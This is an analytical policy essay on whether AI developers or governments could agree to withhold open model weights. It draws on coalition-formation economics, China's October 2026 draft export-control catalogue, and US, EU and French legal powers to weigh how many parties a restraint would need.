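Revenue is the obvious pressure on developers to withhold weights. People's Daily maintains that companies can publish weights and still earn money from hosting, agent services and fine-tuning. That works best while a developer can't meet demand for its own service. If Moonshot obtained enough chips to serve everyone who wanted Kimi, every outside host would compete with it for customers, possibly at a lower price. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and it cannot raise its prices far while others offer the same model.

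A stock listing might add to the pressure to withhold weights, because shareholders would question why the company gives away its main asset. So far, that has not stopped Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did MiniMax, and then published GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. But eight months is a short time, and a falling share price could lead either company to reconsider. Moonshot is the next case to watch because it is also seeking a listing, according to a July Reuters report that Krywko links to.

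Another theory, that companies publish weights while they are behind and stop once they catch up, fits Meta but not Moonshot. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Wonder when it reached the frontier. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, twelve days after the model placed second on a leading index, so a negotiator could not have relied on success to make Moonshot more secretive.

Fear of misuse seems to affect what companies publish more than whether they publish. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Removing such material could preserve the value of closed access for cyber defence, but it would not help secure an agreement to withhold general-purpose models. It also shows that Moonshot will make some sacrifice to limit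 a particular danger, so a negotiator might get further by asking it to withhold one capability than by asking it to stop publishing weights.

Governments could require developers to withhold weights, though China's draft export rules would approve open-source technology automatically. European law does little to encourage or discourage release. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but Constantin points out that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, so it gives developers no reason to publish the strongest ones.

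The American companies would probably respond to different incentives. Amazon and Nvidia don't need their models to earn money directly, so they could stop publishing weights without losing their main business, but this also makes them hard to pressure. Reflection AI would find that harder because it built its identity around open models, and a promise to withhold its best work would remove much of what distinguishes it from larger rivals.

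### How quickly the list goes out of date

A list of proven open-weight developers drawn up on 1 September 2026 would have missed Reflection AI, which released its first model in October, and Amazon, which released its first in-house open-weight model in December. Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, also had a competitive model by then. So three of the eight companies in Amazon's comparison were recent arrivals.

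Rankings changed just as fast. Muse Spark Open was by far the strongest American open model when it was released in mid-October. By 1 December, 47 days later, Inkling 2 Small beat it on eleven of Amazon's twelve benchmarks and Ergo on all but one.

Amazon's speed is the most worrying evidence against relying on a fixed list. According to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, Amazon assembled the team that built Ergo only 11 months before the release. Few companies could do the same, because Amazon had its own chips and data centres, a great deal of money, and experience from Nova, an earlier closed series. But a handful of others have similar resources, and they would gain more from releasing a downloadable model if other developers' restraint made such models scarce.

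As a rough estimate, if newcomers arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance that a list is still complete after t years is e^(−rt). If only Amazon counts as a newcomer, because its first open model ranked first among American models on Raschka's index when it was released, r is about 1. If Reflection AI and Thinking Machines also count, r is about 3.

| Newcomers per year | Chance the list is still complete after six months | After one year |
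|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 37% |
| 3 | 22% | 5% |

One year of arrivals is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, and these three were probably not independent, since all were responding to demand for American alternatives to Chinese models. Not every newcomer matters, either. Of 324 open models that yaroslavvb had tracked by June, only 23 beat every open model before them. None of the autumn's newcomers overtook Moonshot on Raschka's index, so they add little to what a government can download as long as Moonshot keeps publishing. They would start to matter if Moonshot and the other leading Chinese developers agreed to withhold their weights.

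The newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantial sellers of closed models and describes a far larger number of companies publishing open ones. Any restraint on releasing weights has to hold among that larger and less stable group.

Large training projects are visible before they produce a model. A company needs thousands of chips, an experienced team and many months, and Amazon's team existed for most of 2026 before it published a model. A negotiator could list companies by what they are able to train and treat past releases as evidence of willingness to release weights. Amazon would have been on that list in January. The list would be longer and would include companies such as ByteDance that have so far kept their best models closed.

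## Working out how many developers must join

To use a list of capable developers, a negotiator needs to know how far each one's open models lag behind the frontier. The overall open lag is the smallest lag among the developers that still publish weights, because anyone can use the best open model. One developer's signature therefore doesn't increase the overall lag unless every publisher with stronger open models signs too.

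### From a list to a lag

Developer i has lag ℓᵢ, and the open lag L is the smallest ℓᵢ among developers that have not agreed to withhold their weights. Suppose seven developers, A to G, would publish at lags of 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 18 months.

| Who signs | Signatures | Open lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 4 |
| A and B | 2 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 6 |
| A, B, C and D | 4 | 9 |
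| Everyone except B | 6 | 4 |
| Everyone except A | 6 | 3 |

Which firms join matters more than how many. The lag can triple when four firms sign, yet stay the same when six do. D's signature adds three months to the lag if A, B and C have already signed, but nothing if any of them is still publishing weights.

OpenAI's signature on an agreement to withhold weights would have added very little in August 2025, when the company openly released gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss-120b, anyone who wanted that knowledge could have downloaded one of the others.

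A negotiator can also start with the lag that a bargain needs and work out which developers must join. In the earlier example of a government that waits two months for access, the deal was worth signing only if the open lag exceeded five months. Every developer with a lag of five months or less must therefore join, which means A, B and C. The other four need not. A bargain that needed a lag of ten months would require A to E to join.

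In practice, lags are estimates, so the list should include developers just beyond the target. If the estimates could be wrong by two months, D might be at four months and would have to sign as well. Companies that now keep their best models closed belong on the list with a lag of zero, because that would be their lag if they decided to release the weights. Each capability the bargain covers also needs its own calculation. The lag Barry reported on cyber skills is about twice the lag on general indexes, and different companies determine the two figures.

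The lags will also change once some developers sign. A company that builds on its rivals' published weights would fall further behind if the rivals stopped publishing. But a company that saw customers looking for a new supplier might spend more and catch up. If all seven signed, the lag would grow by a month every month until a newcomer arrived.

### The chance that somebody publishes

Some outsiders have no regular habit of publishing, so a negotiator can only estimate the chance that they will. If each of n outsiders has a probability p of publishing a damaging model within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, the chance is 41% for five outsiders and 65% for ten. To keep the yearly risk below 25%, the negotiator could leave out no more than two. With ten outsiders, p would have to be under 3% to stay below the same limit.

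*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the same formula to explain why groups of well-meaning people do harmful things too often. In the paper's model, each agent can take some action alone and wants to take it only if it benefits everyone. Each estimates the action's value with a random error, so a harmful action goes ahead if at least one agent's estimate is positive. When the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent mistakenly acts about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four does is about 50%.

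One of their examples resembles the publication of weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The curse can arise even when every developer means well, so a negotiator cannot remove the risk by establishing that they do. Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for instance by deferring to a majority vote or by acting only when their estimate of the action's value is well above zero. They cite American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until their conference the following February. That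 is encouraging, but the scientists were waiting for a meeting a few months away, and a company asked to withhold its best weights has no such date.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted against the consensus have often done good, and notes that the 2016 paper concedes this about the historical record. Someone who thinks open weights are beneficial will be glad that many companies can publish them. The objection affects whether a restraint is desirable but not the odds that it holds, because the formula depends only on the chance of a release, whether or not the release is a mistake.

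Bostrom and colleagues also apply the argument to agreements that any one party can block by refusing to ratify. If each of ten developers independently had a 10% chance of refusing to sign, all ten would sign only 35% of the time. A negotiator who insists that every developer join, because of the risk from outsiders, may therefore end up with no agreement.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. A frightening cyberattack could make all developers more cautious in the same year, and a new government rule could stop several Chinese companies from publishing weights at once. If half of all years are cautious, and each outsider has a 2% chance of publishing in those years and an 18% chance in the others, the average is still 10%.

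| Outsiders | Chance of a release if they decide independently | Chance if they share good and bad years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% |

Shared influences lower the chance that anyone publishes, because releases cluster in the same years, but they make each year's risk harder to predict. With ten outsiders, the chance that at least one publishes is 18% in a cautious year and 86% in a less cautious one.

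The same approach works for waiting times. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the wait for an adequate substitute as the shortest of several independent random waits, one for each route by which it could arrive. Under his assumptions, the rates of these routes add up. If each outsider publishes a damaging model once every two years on average, five outsiders publish one every 4.8 months on average. The average wait rises to 6 months with four outsiders, 8 with three, 12 with two and 24 with one. Unlike in the fixed-lag example, every signature lengthens the average wait, but later signatures lengthen it far more than earlier ones. Commey's routes also include theft and leaks, which would continue even if every developer signed.

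### Why stable groups tend to be small

These calculations give the number of developers a restraint needs, but not whether that many would join and stay. Economists have studied that problem mainly through environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so the treaty has to give each member a reason to stay. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, required an agreement to be profitable, meaning its members do better than they would without one, and stable, meaning nobody gains by free-riding. Economists usually split stability into two conditions: no member would do better by leaving, and no outsider would do better by joining.

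McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, set out the simplest case. Each of n players chooses whether to contribute to a public good. A contribution costs the contributor c and gives every player, including the contributor, a benefit of b. Because c is larger than b, nobody contributes alone. But nb is larger than c, so everyone would be better off if all contributed. When s players form a coalition and contribute, each member gets sb − c and each outsider gets sb.

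The only stable coalition size is the smallest whole number k with kb ≥ c, the size at which members first at least break even. With ten players, b = 2 and c = 7, three members would get 6 − 7 = −1 each, so they would not contribute. Four would get 8 − 7 = 1 each, so k = 4. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop contributing and the payoff of the one who left drops from 1 to 0, so all four stay. A fifth player would get 10 − 7 = 3 by joining but already gets 8 by staying out. The coalition therefore stops at four, and the ten players gain 52 in total, compared with 130 if all of them joined.

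If b falls to 1, the stable coalition grows to seven, but its members only break even, and full cooperation would now gain the whole group at most 30. Barrett found that large coalitions form when there is little to gain from them, and that when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing treaty does little better than no treaty. Carraro and Siniscalco found that only a few countries would cooperate. The version Carraro published in 1993 adds that payments among the parties can enlarge the group, even to include everyone, provided some of them can commit to staying in.

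Real treaties are larger than this theory predicts. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, notes that the average environmental agreement has 25 member countries. He argues that when an expected member stays away, the others sign only a short agreement and wait for it to come back. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, because a country with more of it will have to cut emissions further in the next round of talks. The country that stays away is worse off because of this lost investment, which gives it a reason to join. Developers could also sign a short agreement, but it is hard to see what a company that keeps publishing weights would lose in the same way.

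Withholding weights also differs from cutting emissions in that it follows the weakest-link rule, which makes cooperation easier. If a bargain needs A, B and C, none of them can leave and still benefit from the others' withholding, so each will join as long as it gains more from the bargain than it gives up by withholding.

The bargain runs into trouble when one of them values it less than that. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) works out which coalitions are stable when the smallest contribution sets the result for everybody. If the players are identical, they need no agreement, because they all want the same level already and nobody gains by providing less. If they differ, the least interested player sets the level. An agreement can raise it only by including that player, who is then worse off than before and leaves. Without payments,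 therefore, no coalition that improves on the starting point is stable.

Suppose that Q units of restraint are worth 2Q to one developer and 10Q to another, and cost each of them Q²/2. On its own, the first developer stops at Q = 2, where it gains 2 and the second gains 18. Their joint gain is highest at Q = 6, where the second gains 42 but the first loses 6. Compared with Q = 2, the first is 8 worse off and the second is 24 better off, so any payment between 8 and 24 from the second to the first leaves both ahead. Caparrós and Finus prove in general that, with suitable payments, at least one coalition that improves matters is stable, and in some cases it includes everyone.

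So the theory offers more hope for withholding weights than for cutting emissions, but only if somebody pays the developer that cares least. The theory also assumes that what a developer loses by withholding weights doesn't depend on what the other developers do, which is wrong for companies that compete for the same customers.

### What the last publisher gains

When a developer stops publishing model weights, its users turn to the developers that still publish. Suppose that customers who insist on a downloadable model are worth 12 units a year in total, shared equally among the publishers. With seven publishers, each gets about 1.7 units. When four have signed the agreement to withhold weights, the remaining three get 4 each. When six have signed, the last one gets all 12, seven times its original share, and its release alone can undo the effect of the other six withholding theirs.

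The central difficulty in designing a restraint is that complete protection needs every developer that could do damage, but the reward for staying out grows with each one that joins. A negotiator who signs the seven developers one at a time, paying each what it earns from publishing at that point, would pay 1.7, then 2, 2.4, 3, 4, 6 and finally 12. The total is 31 units a year, in a market worth 12.

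Caparrós and Finus describe this pattern in cartels, where a firm outside the cartel profits when the members cut their output, because the price rises. In climate policy, outsiders may respond to the members' cuts by emitting more, which economists call leakage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) report in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that leakage makes strong incentives to free-ride even stronger. Reputation probably also adds to the incentive to stay out. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses a game in which a developer tends towards partial openness when its model starts out weak and openness brings a large gain in reputation. If only one company still published new models, it would get all the attention that developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai now share.

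The same effect undermines the earlier estimate of risk, which kept each outsider's chance of publishing at 10% however many others had signed. Suppose instead that the chance is 10% with ten outsiders, 15% with five, 30% with two and 50% with one. The chance of at least one release is then 65%, 56%, 51% and 50% respectively. Getting nine of the ten developers to sign therefore reduces the risk by less than a quarter.

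Two things limit what the last publisher can earn. Models that the others published before signing remain free to download, so it has the market to itself only once its new model is clearly better than those. Some customers would also move to closed services, shrinking the market. If the last publisher is G, its models arrive 18 months late and do little harm to the agreement, although 12 units a year might pay for a stronger model next time. The worst case is a holdout with a short lag, such as B, which would have both the market and a model good enough to ruin the agreement.

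The last publisher's bargaining power also depends on the others keeping their promises even if it refuses to sign. If their promises lapsed without its signature, refusing would bring back the crowded market and earn it 1.7 units instead of 12. This is the main attraction of a minimum-participation clause. McEvoy and Stranlund call a player critical when its refusal would stop a worthwhile coalition from forming, and a critical player that cares only about money always joins. But when players decide in turn, the early ones refuse because they know that enough later ones will be critical. With ten players and k = 4, the first six stay out and the last four join. Developers would therefore have a reason to announce early and publicly that they will never sign.

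People also refuse profitable deals if somebody else would earn more by staying out. In laboratory experiments, McEvoy and Stranlund found that profitable coalitions formed less often as the gap between members' and free-riders' earnings grew. They also describe earlier experiments in which groups of seven succeeded less often when a public good needed five contributors than when it needed three. Company boards may not behave like students in a laboratory, but a board might well refuse to give up revenue that would go straight to a named competitor.

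### When partial participation is still worth having

An incomplete restraint may be enough for an access bargain if the developers who don't join are far enough behind. In the example with a two-month wait, the government gained L units from the offer, where L is the lag in months, and lost 5 from the limits it had to accept. If only A signs, the lag is 4 months and the government is 1 unit short. Adding B brings it to break-even, adding C puts it 1 unit ahead, and adding D puts it 4 units ahead. If C refused, A and B would have given up their open releases for nothing, so they have good reason to ask whether C will sign before they do.

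Extra months can help defenders even when the bargain fails, because attackers cannot download a capability that nobody has published. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) estimated how long a head start defenders need in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They modelled a race over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, build, test and ship a repair, and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. Giving both sides the same model helped the defender very little. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per round. It fell to 0.26 when only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was one generation behind.

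In Landolt and colleagues' model, the best head start was 12 weeks when the two sides contested one flaw and 24 weeks when they contested two. In the seven-developer example, the lag is about 13 weeks if nobody signs and 26 if A, B and C do. Those three signatures would therefore lengthen defenders' head start from roughly the best length for one flaw to slightly more than the best length for two. The best lengths are uncertain because the success rates came from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and because the results depend on how much the researchers assumed delay would harm the developer. The comparison also assumes that attackers can't use the closed models through an ordinary account.

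A head start is useful only to those who act within it. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender deploys protection before an adversary gets an equivalent model and before a planned public release. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ a year, adversaries acquire a substitute at rate λ, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

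The table applies it to a one-year window in which each outsider adds 1 to λ. The fast defender takes 4.8 months on average to deploy, and the slow one takes two years.

| Outsiders still publishing | Fast defender protected in time | Slow defender protected in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 55% | 18% |
| 1 | 69% | 26% |
| 0 | 92% | 39% |

Reducing the outsiders from four to two raises the fast defender's chance by 17 percentage points and the slow one's by only 7. The fast defender might be a large software company, and the slow one a hospital with old equipment. With four outsiders, matching the fast defender's deployment speed would help the slow defender almost as much as having all four outsiders sign. The bottom row is too optimistic for both defenders, because thieves could still obtain a model after every developer had signed.

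Defenders seem to work faster when they feel more threatened. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes Black October, a wave of critical software flaws. His best guess is that patching sped up afterwards as more people and money came in. If defenders move fastest once the danger is obvious, they may waste some of the quiet months gained by withholding weights, unless the signatories use that time to give the people who maintain important software access to closed models.

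Commey also warns that withholding can delay defenders more than attackers. A well-funded state agency may steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, while a small company that maintains widely used software goes without. In his model, restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Partial restraint is most vulnerable to this problem if attackers can use the remaining publisher's model but defenders cannot, for instance because procurement rules keep Chinese models out of government offices. The signatories can reduce the harm by offering those defenders hosted access.

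## Choosing companies or governments as the parties

Every developer that could undermine a restraint on releasing weights is subject to some country's law. Of the sixteen companies listed earlier plus Anthropic, eight are Chinese, eight are American and one is French. A negotiator can ask these seventeen companies for a promise, or ask their three home governments to impose the same rule on all of them.

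If each company independently had a 10% chance of refusing, all seventeen would sign only 17% of the time. Three governments would all sign about as often even if each independently had a 45% chance of refusing. Governments can therefore be the better parties to approach even if each is much harder to persuade than a company. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of approaching governments, because a weak developer's refusal would matter little, while China's refusal would leave eight companies free to publish their model weights.

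Laws also bind companies that a list of signatories would miss. The arrival of Amazon, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines would have made such a list out of date within months, but all three are American, so an American law would have covered them from the start.

Governments can also offer more than companies can. An agreement to withhold weights probably has to compensate whoever values it least, and Moonshot seems to publish its weights mainly because it lacks chips. Other AI companies can't fix that shortage, because the US government decides which chips may go to China. The government could offer to relax its limits, although the extra chips would also help Moonshot train stronger models.

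The advantage of a company pact is speed. A few chief executives could agree in weeks to hold back their next models, as far as antitrust law allows, while a new law can take years. But Chinese companies probably could not join against their government's wishes, so the Chinese government would in effect be a party to either kind of agreement.

### China's draft export catalogue

China has gone further than most countries in writing rules that could apply to published weights. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, according to the official text on the state news agency's website (新华网, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing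 clusters and information processing. The rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

An annex contains the technical limits. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, explains that the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests:

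- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks in the global top ten.

The first two limits are fixed, while the third changes as new models are released. They also cover different models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the global top ten. It isn't clear which ranking would count, and a model can be in the top ten on one index but not on another.

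Other entries depend on what went into a model or what it is for. Exports of a model that provides a service would be restricted if it was trained on "important data", a category in Chinese data law, and prohibited if it was trained on the more sensitive "core data". The ministries would also prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. Some agent technology would need a licence, such as a system that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once to a set standard of speed and consistency, as would some technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

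One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the listed technologies, and this includes exports that they have begun but not finished. The duty applies in four cases:

- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology to a foreign party;
- it licenses Chinese technology for use abroad;
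- ownership or actual control of the technology's owner passes to a foreign party;
- the ministry requires registration by a separate notice.

The exporter must identify itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. It must also decide for itself whether its technology is on China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports, as the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

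The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries have adopted a final version since then. On 22 October, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) still described the final catalogue as pending.

### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. The rules would therefore not cover Kimi K3's weights, which have been public since July. But a new model's weights enter the public domain only when the developer publishes them, so the first upload could still count as an export.

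China's Ministry of Commerce appears to count open-sourcing AI technology as a technology export. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson listed it among the technology exports that would receive automatic licences or similar treatment. The spokesperson said the system for these exports would basically amount to "即报即出", meaning roughly that a company can export as soon as it reports the export.

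Companies have acted on the same understanding. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The registration duty had begun six days earlier. The account also assured AI companies they could carry on with their commercial plans as usual, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

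An open-weight licence gives foreigners permission to use Chinese technology, which is the second of the four cases. The first publication of a model that meets one of the three tests is therefore very probably an export under the draft. Officials intend to approve such exports automatically, but registering them is awkward because a public download has no single recipient, destination or price.

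The draft treats other ways of reaching foreign customers quite differently:

| How foreign users get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or light version on a device | Outside the controls |
| Download of weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| First publication of the weights | Export with automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export; automatic licence possible |
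| Private copy on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |

These rules might encourage some companies to publish their weights. A developer would need an ordinary licence to give a German bank a private copy of its newest model to run on the bank's own servers. If the developer published the weights instead, it would get a licence automatically, and the bank could download them.

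The duty to register has not visibly slowed releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement, even though the model's second place on a leading index seems to meet the top-ten test.

Even so, the draft would give Beijing most of what it needs to restrict open releases. It defines which models are covered and requires their developers to report a release in advance. If officials stopped granting licences automatically, a Chinese company would need their permission to publish. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, which would keep the rule focused on recent models.

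The ban on technology for generating malicious code could have more immediate effects. Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The draft excludes that model because its weights are already public. If officials decided that a successor fell under the ban, automatic licensing would presumably not exempt it. But the ban may be meant for specialised attack tools, not general models that happen to be good at hacking.

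### How far Beijing might go

The draft followed a debate among Chinese legal scholars about "tiered governance", in which more sensitive models would face stricter controls. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic and general-purpose open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology central to national security would stay closed, with limited exceptions.

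Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, and any whose published weights could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. This is close to a restraint on particular capabilities, and it would still allow most releases.

By early July, China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings raised the possibility of making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak or steal AI technology. The same month, policy analysts told Shen (2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*) that the rules might be about to change. By late July, CCTV's commentary account was explaining tiered control to ordinary readers.

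The October draft adopted Chen's tiers but was less strict. Chen would have required frontier developers to pass a security assessment before publishing, while the ministries would license the same releases automatically. The ministries had consulted the main companies beforehand, which may partly explain the difference. Webster judged in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control, and the draft allows it to move toward either.

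China has strong reasons to keep publishing weights. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Publishing lets developers worldwide improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. It also gives banks, ministries and the armed forces a model they can run offline and that no foreign supplier can switch off.

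Open weights are also part of what China offers other countries. In July, 29 states became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised to ease technology exports among the organization's members. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. So China already has a strategy for gaining influence through access to AI, and it depends on giving models away. Under an access bargain built on closed models, China would have to weaken its own offer to strengthen an American one, unless it could sell access on the same terms.

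An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that Beijing can also feel relaxed because hardly anyone can run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the only country that can, the United States, has better models of its own. This argument is weak when applied to a model like Kimi K3, which foreign hosting companies were renting out on the day its weights appeared.

Chinese companies disagree about whether to release weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. At Alibaba, according to Chinese press reports from January, technical staff wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. Z.ai also used to keep its main model closed. It switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, and its product director, Li Zixuan, said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API. If Beijing agreed to restrict weight releases,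 ByteDance and Alibaba's managers would lose little, but Z.ai could lose much of its foreign business.

### What Washington, Brussels and Paris could require

The US government can control access to closed models, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. Its power over open release is much less certain, because US export regulations do not apply to published technology and software. A developer could argue that publishing its weights removes them from the department's authority.

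The department avoided this problem in its last general rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025. The rule required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. Their conclusion seems right for published models but, given the June order, too broad for unpublished ones.

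A ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. It is less clear that weights are speech, since people cannot read them as they read code, but a company that wanted to publish them would have a serious argument. Congress could give the government a firmer legal basis for a ban by passing a law covering the release of specified models. A statute would also be harder to reverse than an executive order. The June controls lasted 18 days, and the 2025 framework never took effect, so a Chinese negotiator would have reason to doubt an American promise backed only by the executive.

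American politicians have worried more about Chinese models being used in the United States than about American weights going abroad. By July, people in Washington were discussing whether to ban open models by country of origin, or at least label them. Such a ban could keep the Chinese model Kimi out of American offices, but governments elsewhere could still download it, so the ban would not help an access bargain.

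The European Union has clearer powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit in the Chinese draft. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will, which may give the Commission some warning before a release. The developer must also test the model and reduce serious risks, even if the weights are open.

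Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw the model or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover foreign companies that offer models in Europe as well as Mistral. But they exist to enforce the Act and deal with risks, so the Commission would struggle to use them just to preserve the bargaining value of closed models. A recall also achieves little once people have copied the weights.

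France has less room to act alone, because the EU AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. France could try export law instead. EU export rules on goods with both civilian and military uses let a member state control extra items for public security, as France did in 2024 for quantum computers and some chipmaking technology. But those rules exempt information in the public domain, so France would face much the same difficulty as the United States. A negotiator who wanted Mistral covered would probably need the Commission to enforce the restraint and the French government to support it.

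### Where governments could agree

The United States and China can contact each other directly through the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026. The two governments could also use these contacts to give notice of a coming release, because reports of an accident or attack come too late to restrain publication of the weights. Moonshot gave less than two weeks' notice of Kimi K3's weights, which left time only for preliminary tests. With two months' notice, British and American institutes could have tested the model properly, and governments could have asked for changes.

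Notice and testing could be the basis of a joint standard for open-weight models. Both governments would name the dangerous abilities to test for, and developers would publish a model only after it had passed. This would require much less of China than a general halt, and Chinese scholars such as Huang already favour something similar. It would protect the value of closed models for cyber defence. But companies could still publish models that excelled at everything else, so a government that wanted a general-purpose model could still get one for free.

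On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a wider agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 is a convenient group for this purpose because its members include the United States, China, France and the EU. None of these four themes requires a limit on publishing weights, but disclosure rules could provide the advance notice that such a limit needs.

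An agreement made through the United Nations could include almost every government. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) that Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Most UN members have no developer able to publish a frontier model, so their signatures would not prevent any releases, and waiting for them could delay the restraint. They matter as potential customers in an access bargain. A small group of governments could agree on the restraint first, then use the UN to offer access to the others.

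### How many signatures governments would save

Two governments, China and the United States, could bind sixteen of the seventeen companies. With the EU, three could bind all of them. But these governments do not contribute equally, as the figures from Raschka and Amazon show:

| Governments that stop new releases | Strongest developer still publishing | Open lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moonshot | About 3 months |
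| United States only | Moonshot | About 3 months |
| China only | Amazon | About 6 months |
| China and the United States | Probably Mistral | More than 6 months |

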